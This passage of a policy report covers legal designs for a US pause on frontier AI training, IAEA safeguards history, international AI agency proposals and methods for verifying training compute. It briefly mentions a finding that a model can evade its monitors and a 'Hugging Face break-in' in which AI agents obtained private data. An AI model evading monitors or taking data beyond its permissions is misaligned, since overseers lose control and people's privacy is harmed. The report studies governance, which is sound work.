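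Senator Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* falls between these designs. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and forbid companies to deploy an advanced model unless they took part, though they would not have to pass the tests. An earlier bipartisan Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have put that office in the Commerce Department, but it lapsed in January 2025.

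| Plan | Could it stop training? | Who decides | How a restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Yes | Congress for the bans; the new department for approvals | New legislation for the bans; department rules for the pause |
| Amodei, June 2026 | No, only release | Government, using an outside evaluation | Presumably a successful retest |
| ControlAI | Yes | Independent regulator | The regulator grants a licence |
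| Permanent CAISI | No | Nobody; it only tests | Nothing to lift |
| Hawley, 2025 | No, only release | Congress sets the duty; the Energy Department runs the tests | The company takes part |

If any federal agency refused a developer a license, the developer could normally challenge the decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, unless Congress provided a different process. Export control law exempts most decisions made under it from this kind of review, so even the strictest licensing agency could give developers more legal protection than Anthropic had in June.

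### How a new authority could survive in court

Developers would probably argue that a ban on training or release violates the First Amendment. Courts have accepted that computer code can be speech, but they let the government regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The government's main aim was to stop people from using the program, not to suppress an idea. The government could defend a law aimed at a model's measured ability to break into computers on similar grounds, but not a law against models that spread "dangerous ideas".

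Requiring approval before release adds another risk, because courts are especially suspicious of licences to speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship system and required that censors decide quickly, justify any ban and face prompt review by a judge. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech in the same way. Congress could reduce the risk by writing those safeguards into the law and exempting research papers. A ban on training is easier to defend than a ban on publishing weights, because running a data centre communicates nothing, though developers would argue that training is how they prepare to speak.

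Congress may delegate details to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. This requirement is usually easy to meet. In 2001 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to set air standards "requisite to protect the public health". A law requiring an AI regulator to block models that substantially increase the risk of mass-casualty attacks would be at least as specific. The power in the House bill to adjust the compute threshold every year would be safer from legal challenge if Congress said what the adjustment should achieve.

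Giving private parties the power to decide is a greater problem. The Court last struck down federal statutes for delegating too much power in 1935. In one of those cases, *Schechter Poultry*, trade groups drafted codes for their own industries, the president approved them, and antitrust law did not apply. A pacing law that let frontier companies write their own binding limits would look uncomfortably similar. Amodei's licensed evaluators could test models and make recommendations, but a public official should make the final decision.

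Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan to move electricity generation away from coal under the decades-old Clean Air Act. Stopping a company worth more than a trillion dollars from developing its main product would surely count as such a power. Congress can meet the requirement by expressly authorising the regulator to stop training, including training of models for internal use only. A law that merely told an agency to "promote safe AI" would be open to the same challenge as the existing statutes.

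A judge would also have to review technical findings, such as a conclusion that a model can evade its monitors. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have interpreted ambiguous statutes without deferring to the agency. But in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Congress should therefore define the legal terms itself and expressly leave the risk assessment to the regulator. The regulator would still have to publish its evidence and answer serious objections, which would be much harder if it relied on a classified benchmark like the NSA's.

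In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people whom the SEC accused of fraud had a right to a jury trial when the agency sought civil fines. An AI regulator would therefore be safer asking a court to impose fines, though it could still decide on licences itself.

### Whether incumbents would capture the regulator

Regulatory capture happens when an agency serves the companies it is supposed to control. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* compares AI regulation to the US meat inspection law of 1906. The big Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection because it helped them export to Europe. They also got taxpayers to keep paying for the inspectors, while smaller competitors faced compliance costs that were easier for large companies to bear.

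The suspicion is stronger when the market leader asks for a pause. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggested that any leader would want its rivals to stop catching up, but said Anthropic's leaders seemed sincere. Even so, a rule can protect Anthropic from competition whatever its leaders intended. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would let incumbents keep selling models they had already released while preventing newcomers from training large ones, although the precursor ban might also force incumbents to withdraw their products.

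Supporters of regulation can reply that a high compute threshold spares small developers, who cannot afford such training runs. That answer works for start-ups but not for a well-funded challenger like the fifth developer. Supporters can also point out that voluntary oversight already gives the companies enormous influence, since each can choose its own auditor under the White House Accord. Casar said that no other industry lets companies make commitments based on their own tolerance for risk. The meat law protected the packers, but it also gave federal inspectors the power to condemn unfit meat.

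Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, partly because the company had more engineers and knew the aircraft better. An AI regulator would be tempted to do the same because few people outside the frontier companies have trained a frontier model. It could reduce its dependence on those companies by paying competitive salaries, assigning evaluators itself instead of letting developers pick them, and limiting how soon officials can take jobs with the companies they regulated. Private evaluators competing for developers' business would have an incentive to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

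### What a duty to stop would leave unsolved

A statutory duty to stop would remove most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with one another. The Sherman Act would still apply to any private agreement that went beyond the statute, such as one to wait another three months after the government lifted the pause.

Congress can regulate US companies' work abroad if it says so clearly, and it can keep foreign models off the US market, but it cannot make a Chinese company stop training in China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement with Beijing on basic inspections and safety standards.

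A statute could make the international bargain less stable. If the Chinese company resumed training in the fifth month, American companies bound only by a private contract could do the same, but under a statutory pause they would have to wait for the government, and the Chinese company would know that. Congress could let the department suspend the pause when a foreign developer starts a large training run. But the department would need reliable evidence from abroad, and American companies eager to resume would have an incentive to tell it that China was cheating.

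## How the International Atomic Energy Agency gets and uses its authority

No US regulator has a right to enter a Chinese data centre and see whether a training run has stopped, but an international body makes similar visits to nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a model for several proposed AI authorities, checks that governments are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. According to the IAEA, it made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024, under agreements with 190 states. Its inspectors were almost always there because a government had agreed to let them in.

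### A promise made in another treaty

The agency's founding treaty, called its Statute, took effect on 29 July 1957. It gives the agency the job of spreading peaceful nuclear technology while trying to keep its help from being used for military purposes. Under Article III, the agency may apply safeguards, which are its inspections and accounting, to material and equipment that it supplies or arranges. It may also apply them to other nuclear activities if the states concerned ask. A country can therefore join without giving up nuclear weapons or letting the agency inspect anything the country built itself.

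The duty not to build nuclear weapons comes mainly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970. Countries that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise in Article II never to make or acquire one. They also promise in Article III to accept safeguards, but each still has to conclude its own agreement with the agency. Regional treaties, the first of them in Latin America, contain similar promises.

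| Document | Date | What a state accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | In force 1957 | Membership, and safeguards on what the agency supplies |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | In force 1970 | For most states, no nuclear weapons and a duty to accept safeguards |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Model text 1971 | Accounting and inspection for all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| Additional Protocol | Model text 1997 | Wider reporting and access |

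A state has to consent to each of these separately. Even the rules on inspectors that the agency's board approved in 1961 bind a state only if its agreement incorporates them, according to the IAEA's 2022 glossary of safeguards terms. The agency therefore verifies a promise that a state has made elsewhere but has no power to impose one. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) reach the same view in their study of how safeguards developed.

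India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and the agency inspects only the items listed in its agreements with them. It concluded that those items remained in peaceful use in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. That conclusion can be correct even though India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons and nearly everyone believes Israel has them too, because the agreements don't cover the weapons programmes.

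A comprehensive agreement gives the agency much stronger rights. It covers all nuclear material in peaceful use on the state's territory or under its control anywhere, including material the state has failed to declare. The agreement binds the government, which must use national law to make its power companies and laboratories cooperate. The government can object to individual inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced ones.

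### How inspectors check a declaration

Under a comprehensive agreement, safeguards resemble a financial audit in which the auditor can also put a lock on the safe.

1. The state declares its nuclear material and describes the design of each plant that will handle it. Since 1992 the agency has asked for the first design information as soon as a government decides to build. Before that, a state could wait until 180 days before material arrived.
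2. Each plant keeps accounts. It adds what came in to its opening stock, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with a physical count. Any difference is "material unaccounted for".
3. Inspectors compare the plant's books with the state's reports, count items, measure some of them and send samples to a laboratory.
4. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If a seal on a store is intact and the video shows nobody moving the containers, inspectors need not measure everything again.
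5. Under the Additional Protocol, the state also reports on activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

The last step is meant to find what a state left out of its declaration. In 2019 and 2020 the agency used this wider access in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at places Iran had not declared, its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board in a published statement. By mid-2025, 144 of the 191 states with some kind of safeguards agreement had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA.

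The agency treats a broken seal or a locked door as a possible "anomaly", which the state has to explain. Neither one proves that the state is making a bomb.

### A worked example with 8 kilograms of plutonium

The agency plans its inspections around a unit called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures allow for material lost during manufacture. Critics have long considered them too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

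Suppose a country stores plutonium oxide in 100 sealed cans, each holding 1 kilogram of plutonium. To obtain one significant quantity, it empties eight cans and puts dummies on the shelf. Inspectors who pick 25 cans at random and measure them have a 91 percent chance of picking at least one dummy:

1 − (75/100 × 74/99 × 73/98 × 72/97 × 71/96 × 70/95 × 69/94 × 68/93) ≈ 0.91

The fractions give the chance that all eight dummies are among the 75 cans the inspectors don't measure. The IAEA's 2001 glossary sets a "high" detection probability at 90 percent, so measuring 25 cans is enough. It sets a "low" probability at 20 percent, which requires measuring only three.

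The country could instead remove 80 grams from every can. Each would then be 8 percent short, and an inspector who only checked that the cans contained plutonium would not notice. Inspectors therefore measure some items much more precisely than others.

Large plants are harder to check than storage sites. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel and can measure it only to within 1 percent, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore cannot rely on the annual accounts alone.

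Inspectors also have to find the loss in time. The agency assumes that a state has already built and tested everything else a bomb needs, so it could turn plutonium oxide into metal parts in about one to three weeks. The agency's standard goal is to detect the loss of such material within one month. The goal is three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, because the state would first have to separate it, and one year for low-enriched uranium.

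If the country empties its eight cans the day after an inspection, it could finish the metal parts before the inspectors return. Cameras can help inspectors find out sooner, but inspectors can't stop the country from taking the material. Safeguards work mainly by making a government fear early discovery, and that fear depends on how other governments would respond.

### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

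Article XII of the Statute sets out what happens when a state breaks its agreement:

1. The inspectors report to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states.
2. The Board decides by simple majority whether the state has failed to comply. No member has a veto.
3. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation, and reports it to all the agency's members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
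4. The Security Council can order the state to comply and impose sanctions. This takes nine of its 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

The agency has few penalties of its own. It can stop its technical help to a state, ask for the return of material it supplied, and suspend the state's membership rights if two-thirds of the members voting agree. These penalties would have little effect on a government that can enrich its own uranium.

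The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council but sets no deadline, so governments can delay the report for diplomatic reasons. Once the Council receives the report, any permanent member can veto enforcement action.

A state can also withdraw from the NPT under Article X, on three months' notice, if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement normally ends at the same time, and the inspectors lose their right of access. Leaving only the agency does not end the safeguards agreement. When North Korea left the agency in 1994, its agreement stayed in force because it was still a party to the NPT.

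### Iraq and North Korea

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme. Part of it was close to research sites under safeguards, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). The agency had the legal right to ask about undeclared material, but it had mostly checked what governments told it. The discovery led to the Additional Protocol.

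Iraq is the main exception to the rule that inspection needs consent. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and let the agency's inspectors go wherever they needed to. Iraq accepted because it had just lost a war. The agency's extra powers came from the Council, and no other country has faced inspections on those terms.

The agency detected that North Korea's declaration was false, but enforcement failed. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992. That year the agency's samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the NPT, and the Board reported it to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions, so the Council only urged North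 Korea to cooperate.

A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme only after that test, more than 13 years after the Board's report.

### Iran up to December 2026

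Iran joined the NPT in 1970 and concluded a comprehensive safeguards agreement in 1974. In 2002 the agency began investigating reports of secret nuclear work there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). This time the whole procedure worked, at least formally. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not. The Council suspended those measures under a 2015 agreement, but they returned in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

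On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance for not cooperating fully over the undeclared material. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The agency replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency was probably right about the law, but it could not force Iran to admit inspectors.

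The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent just before the attacks. That stockpile contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month. When it reported on 13 November 2026, it had not been able to check the stockpile for 17 months.

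Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites in late 2025, but their only recent visit was to the Bushehr power plant in September 2026. In the November report, the agency told governments that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency also does not know the exact location of one declared enrichment plant near Isfahan.

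Diplomacy and enforcement have both stalled. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on a way to resume inspections, but that Iran ended the agreement in November after another critical Board resolution. The Board did not refer Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, 15 months after its finding of non-compliance. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, and Russia and China voted against.

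Eight days later those two countries vetoed a US draft to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the Council's 15 members supported it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*). They would probably also veto a new resolution based on the Board's report.

Iran argues that the attacks, not its own choices, ended normal inspections. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that inspections could not resume while the United States was threatening Iran, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

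Iran has some reason to object to inspections, since the bombed buildings are dangerous and reporting the uranium's location could help an enemy choose targets. But the danger inside them does not explain why Iran has also kept inspectors out of undamaged buildings. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that on 18 November Grossi proposed that inspectors return in gradual, technical steps.

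Iran also disputes part of the Security Council's authority. In a letter of 2 December, it argued that the Council resolution endorsing the 2015 agreement had expired in October 2025, so nobody could still issue reports under it (Tehran Times, *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*, 2026). Even if Iran is right, it must still admit inspectors under the NPT and its safeguards agreement.

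### Why so many states accepted inspection

Despite these failures, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has let the agency check its nuclear material. The physics of nuclear weapons made this easier. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and neither exists in nature in useful amounts. Producing them takes specialised plants, which are usually large and expensive. Inspectors can weigh the material, which comes in kilogram quantities, and handling it leaves radioactive traces that are hard to clean up.

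In return, Article IV of the NPT recognises countries' right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises them access to the technology. Article VI commits all parties, including those with nuclear weapons, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The treaty also bars members from selling nuclear material or specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material involved. This gave governments that wanted to import a reactor in the 1970s a practical reason to accept inspectors.

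The great powers supported the system because they did not want more countries to have the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union, enemies in most other respects, worked out much of the NPT together in the 1960s. The Statute could take effect only after 18 countries had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also reserves Board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, so the leading powers could expect to take part in the agency's decisions.

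The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. The treaty does not require them to accept safeguards, as it does its other parties, but all five have made "voluntary offer" agreements. Each gives the agency a list of civilian sites, and the agency chooses which ones to inspect. For 2024, the agency concluded that nuclear material at the selected sites had stayed in peaceful use or that the state had withdrawn it as its agreement allows.

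The five countries made their voluntary offers partly in response to complaints that inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The offers don't limit the five countries' arsenals. These countries face the lightest inspections and can also veto enforcement against any country, including themselves.

The agency's safeguards system took decades to build. The first rules, in 1961, covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, along with their fuel and small research facilities. The agency added larger reactors in 1964, and plants that separate plutonium or make fuel between 1966 and 1968. Its Board approved the model for comprehensive agreements in April 1971, almost 14 years after the Statute took effect, and the Additional Protocol 26 years later, in 1997. France had tested its first bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, before the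 Board approved either document. Both countries joined the NPT in 1992 as recognised nuclear-weapon states.

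## Existing UN bodies and proposals for an international AI agency

As of early December 2026, AI had no counterpart to the IAEA. The United Nations had a scientific panel and an annual conference on AI, but neither could give orders to a company or a government. Proposals for stronger measures ranged from a public list of countries that regulated AI badly to a treaty that members could enforce by sabotage.

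### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals for three years. They review existing research and write one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies and others that lasts up to two days a year. Both mandates exclude military AI, and neither includes a right to test a model or visit a data centre.

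The UN General Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote. Six months later, it approved the choice of experts by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026).

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations came from 163 countries. The delegations did not negotiate an agreement, and the two co-chairs summarised the discussion. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging, none of which concerns the pace of frontier AI development. They are AI's promise for development, the gap between countries that can build it and those that cannot, human rights (especially children's), and the need for cooperation.

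The Panel's first report puts the US share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75 percent and China's at about 15 percent, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A pause backed by these two governments could therefore cover about nine-tenths of that computing power. The Panel's co-chairs declined to recommend any policy because they thought doing so would politicise their evidence.

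The second Global Dialogue on AI Governance will meet in New York in May 2027, and nobody has yet authorised a third. The co-chairs for the New York meeting must consult governments about priorities for international AI governance, so a government could raise the idea of a pause in those consultations. Any resulting General Assembly resolution would only be a recommendation.

### A convention, a testing network and the Security Council

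The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 3 excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. A lawyer could argue that the Hugging Face break-in met that exception because the agents obtained private data, but ordinary training would not meet it. The treaty also excludes national defence and lets countries exempt work that protects their national security.

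The Council of Europe's AI convention requires parties to consider whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but each party decides for itself. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories as of mid-2026, including the United States but not China, and only one ratification, by the EU. The EU said it would apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, so ratification gives the EU no new power over training.

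Government testing institutes also have an international network. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They work on shared methods for evaluating models, which could provide the tests used to trigger a pause. But China is not a member, and the network cannot require anyone to submit a model for testing. According to NIST (2026), the US institute intends to use the network partly to "advocate for U.S. interests", so a Chinese developer might not accept the network's results as neutral.

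The UN Security Council is the only existing body that could, in theory, order a worldwide pause. In Resolution 1540 (2004), it required every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. If it found that frontier training threatened international peace, it could likewise require every state to ban training above a compute limit. It could also create an inspectorate, as it did for Iraq in 1991.

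The United States and China can each veto a Security Council order to pause, so one could pass only if both governments already wanted a pause. The order could still be valuable, because it would bind other countries where a developer might move to avoid the limit.

### Early proposals for an agency

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for the most powerful AI. The agency would cover any project above a certain level of capability or resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment. More than three years before Amodei's essay on pacing, they also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. They left out most of the details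 a treaty would need, including who could join and how members would vote.

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI considered an international AI agency in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) but decided not to recommend one yet. It said governments might need an institution with verification and enforcement powers if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated. In the meantime, it recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, which the General Assembly then created.

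Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed a different design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their organisation would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. A country would earn its certificate by regulating its developers to an international standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. A government that stayed out would therefore face trade restrictions even if it had not signed any agreement.

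### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The strictest plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Its 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only under monitoring. It would set a separate limit of 10^23 for additional training of an existing model. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so the limit on chips helps enforce the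 limit on training.

The draft also bans research that could lead to superintelligence by other means. To enforce this ban, inspectors would have to know what researchers were working on, which is much more intrusive than nuclear inspection, where inspectors mostly count material. If a country continued banned research, members could respond with trade restrictions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force, whether or not that country had joined.

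MIRI says the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The plan is still the only one here that includes numbers, and it would go far beyond the six-month halt because it would make training any frontier model illegal.

### The plans of 2026

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among the founders. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who reviewed the text, the organisation covers civilian AI and is open to every state. It would coordinate strategies and technical standards, help members build capacity and promote open-source AI, but its listed functions do not include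 inspection.

WAICO's founding agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Its council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum, so two would be enough if there were only three. It decides by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of those voting. Magliveras warns that staying that small would defeat the organisation's purpose. WAICO might write binding standards later, but the agreement gives it no means of checking data centres in China, let alone in the United States.

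Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that at the UN General Assembly in September, Türkiye called for a UN convention, Singapore for a framework convention, and Germany for mandatory testing and incident reporting. More than 30 countries backed a declaration led by Finland and Norway that called for exploring whether the world needs a new AI institution. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres, at a later summit in Barbados, asked governments to agree by 2027 on a framework with independent oversight.

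Trager's revision of the certification idea is the most developed of the new plans. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of a Foreign Affairs essay of 3 December, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI. He proposes a standards body that a summit declaration could create within months. Its members might require outside evaluation of developers and allow AI to build its successors only under strict supervision and in a way that people can stop. The body would check compliance using data from developers and computing providers. Countries that fell short would go on a public list, and members would limit AI trade with them.

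| Plan | Members | Threshold | Inspection | Who decides | Penalty | States that stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Unspecified | Capability or compute; no number | Of systems, with audits | The agency; voting rule unspecified | Limits on deployment | Unspecified |
| UN advisory body, 2024 | UN members | None | Possibly later | Governments | Possibly later | Unspecified |
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Willing states | Set by the standards | Of countries' regulation | The certifying organisation | Loss of certificate and trade | The same trade limits |
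| MIRI, 2025 | Coalition led by the US and China | Ban above 10^24 operations | Of chips, data centres and research | Member states, with a technical body | Sanctions, up to force | No chips; possible force |
| WAICO, 2026 | Any state; 29 signatories | None | None listed | Consensus, or two-thirds of votes | None listed | No consequence |
| Trager, 2026 | Willing states | Dangerous abilities; no number | None at companies; uses shared data | Members, jointly | Public listing, trade limits | The same listing and limits |

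Trager thinks the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. That seems optimistic about the United States, which voted against a panel that only writes reports. The trade penalties he proposes would also be hard to use against it. He suggests that the Netherlands could refuse to send lithography machines to a listed country, but those machines contain American parts, and many of the chips they make are American designs.

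### Whether chips can do the work of plutonium

Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Making them requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the best chips. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory, much as they count fuel rods.

The comparison with nuclear material weakens after the chips are sold. A state has few ordinary uses for weapons-grade plutonium, but the chips that train a model can also run it for customers. The four companies keep selling their existing models during the six-month halt, so inspectors have to find out what the machines are running instead of sealing them.

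Older training runs were fairly easy to distinguish from running a model for customers, because chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data. Reinforcement learning has made that harder, since much of it consists of a model attempting tasks over and over, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

Nuclear inspection is also easier because the physics does not change. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on its design, but no researcher can cut it a thousandfold. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance has no such floor. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., Epoch AI, 2024) found that this requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 6 × 10^25 at the end of the halt and 1.25 × 10^25 after two years. An agency would have to keep lowering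 its threshold, and it could hardly wait for every parliament to ratify each change. Its founders would have to let a technical body amend the rules, or accept that the limit would soon stop working.

Model weights also differ from nuclear material in that they can be copied. Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot published in 2025, has a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up about a terabyte, which can be sent over a 10-gigabit connection in less than 15 minutes. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the theft would not show up as missing stock, as a theft of plutonium would. An agency could not get the copy back, though it could restrict the computing power available to run it or train it further.

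The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* objects that nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor. This is true of a model's abilities, which testers may miss, but less true of a large training run, which needs a building full of expensive machines. A coordinated pause mainly requires inspectors to find the run.

### How inspectors could check training compute

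*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, starts from a compute threshold, the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. An agreement can set that threshold as total operations, which even a slow cluster can reach if it runs for long enough, or as operations per second. Inspectors would then have to account for all computing power above the threshold. The survey covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether someone could break the rules with many consumer graphics cards.

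Consider a company that wants to reach 10^26 operations in secret during the halt. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. With 16,000 of them, the run would take:

10^26 ÷ (16,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, or about six months

If the company owns 320,000 such chips and has declared them all, the secret run occupies 5 percent of them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it is working on, in a log the owner cannot alter. Inspectors would read the logs of a random sample, and the company would have to show that each snapshot came from a permitted job. Sampling 45 chips would give a good chance of catching the run:

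1 − 0.95^45 ≈ 0.90

Checking 45 of 320,000 chips would give the 90 percent detection probability that the IAEA has treated as high. This result is encouraging, but it assumes chips with trustworthy logs, which companies do not have today, and it applies only to declared chips.

If the company hides the 16,000 chips somewhere else, inspectors have to find the building. Including cooling, the building would draw roughly 22 megawatts, about as much as 18,000 American homes. That much power use is hard to conceal entirely, but the company could easily pass the building off as an ordinary data centre. Sales records and location checks would help. If a chip answers a signal from a trusted server within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because light could not make a longer round trip in that time. Such a check could show that a chip had left the country where its owner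 had registered it.

Inspectors would also need to check chips without learning the company's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps a cluster's network connections and records its traffic, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. Inspectors could then compare the records with the company's account of what the cluster did. The proposal does not try to solve the problem of undeclared computers.

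*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, describes six largely independent verification methods. One uses security features inside chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. But much of the technology still has to be built or tested against serious attackers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that hardware checks are feasible in principle but that some are more mature than others. An agency set up now would therefore have to rely heavily at first on the methods that depend on people.

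### Training spread over many sites

A company could also divide a training run among several data centres. Google said in 2023 that it had trained the largest version of its first Gemini model across more than one. Inspectors can add up the compute if the company has declared every site, but small undeclared sites are a harder problem.

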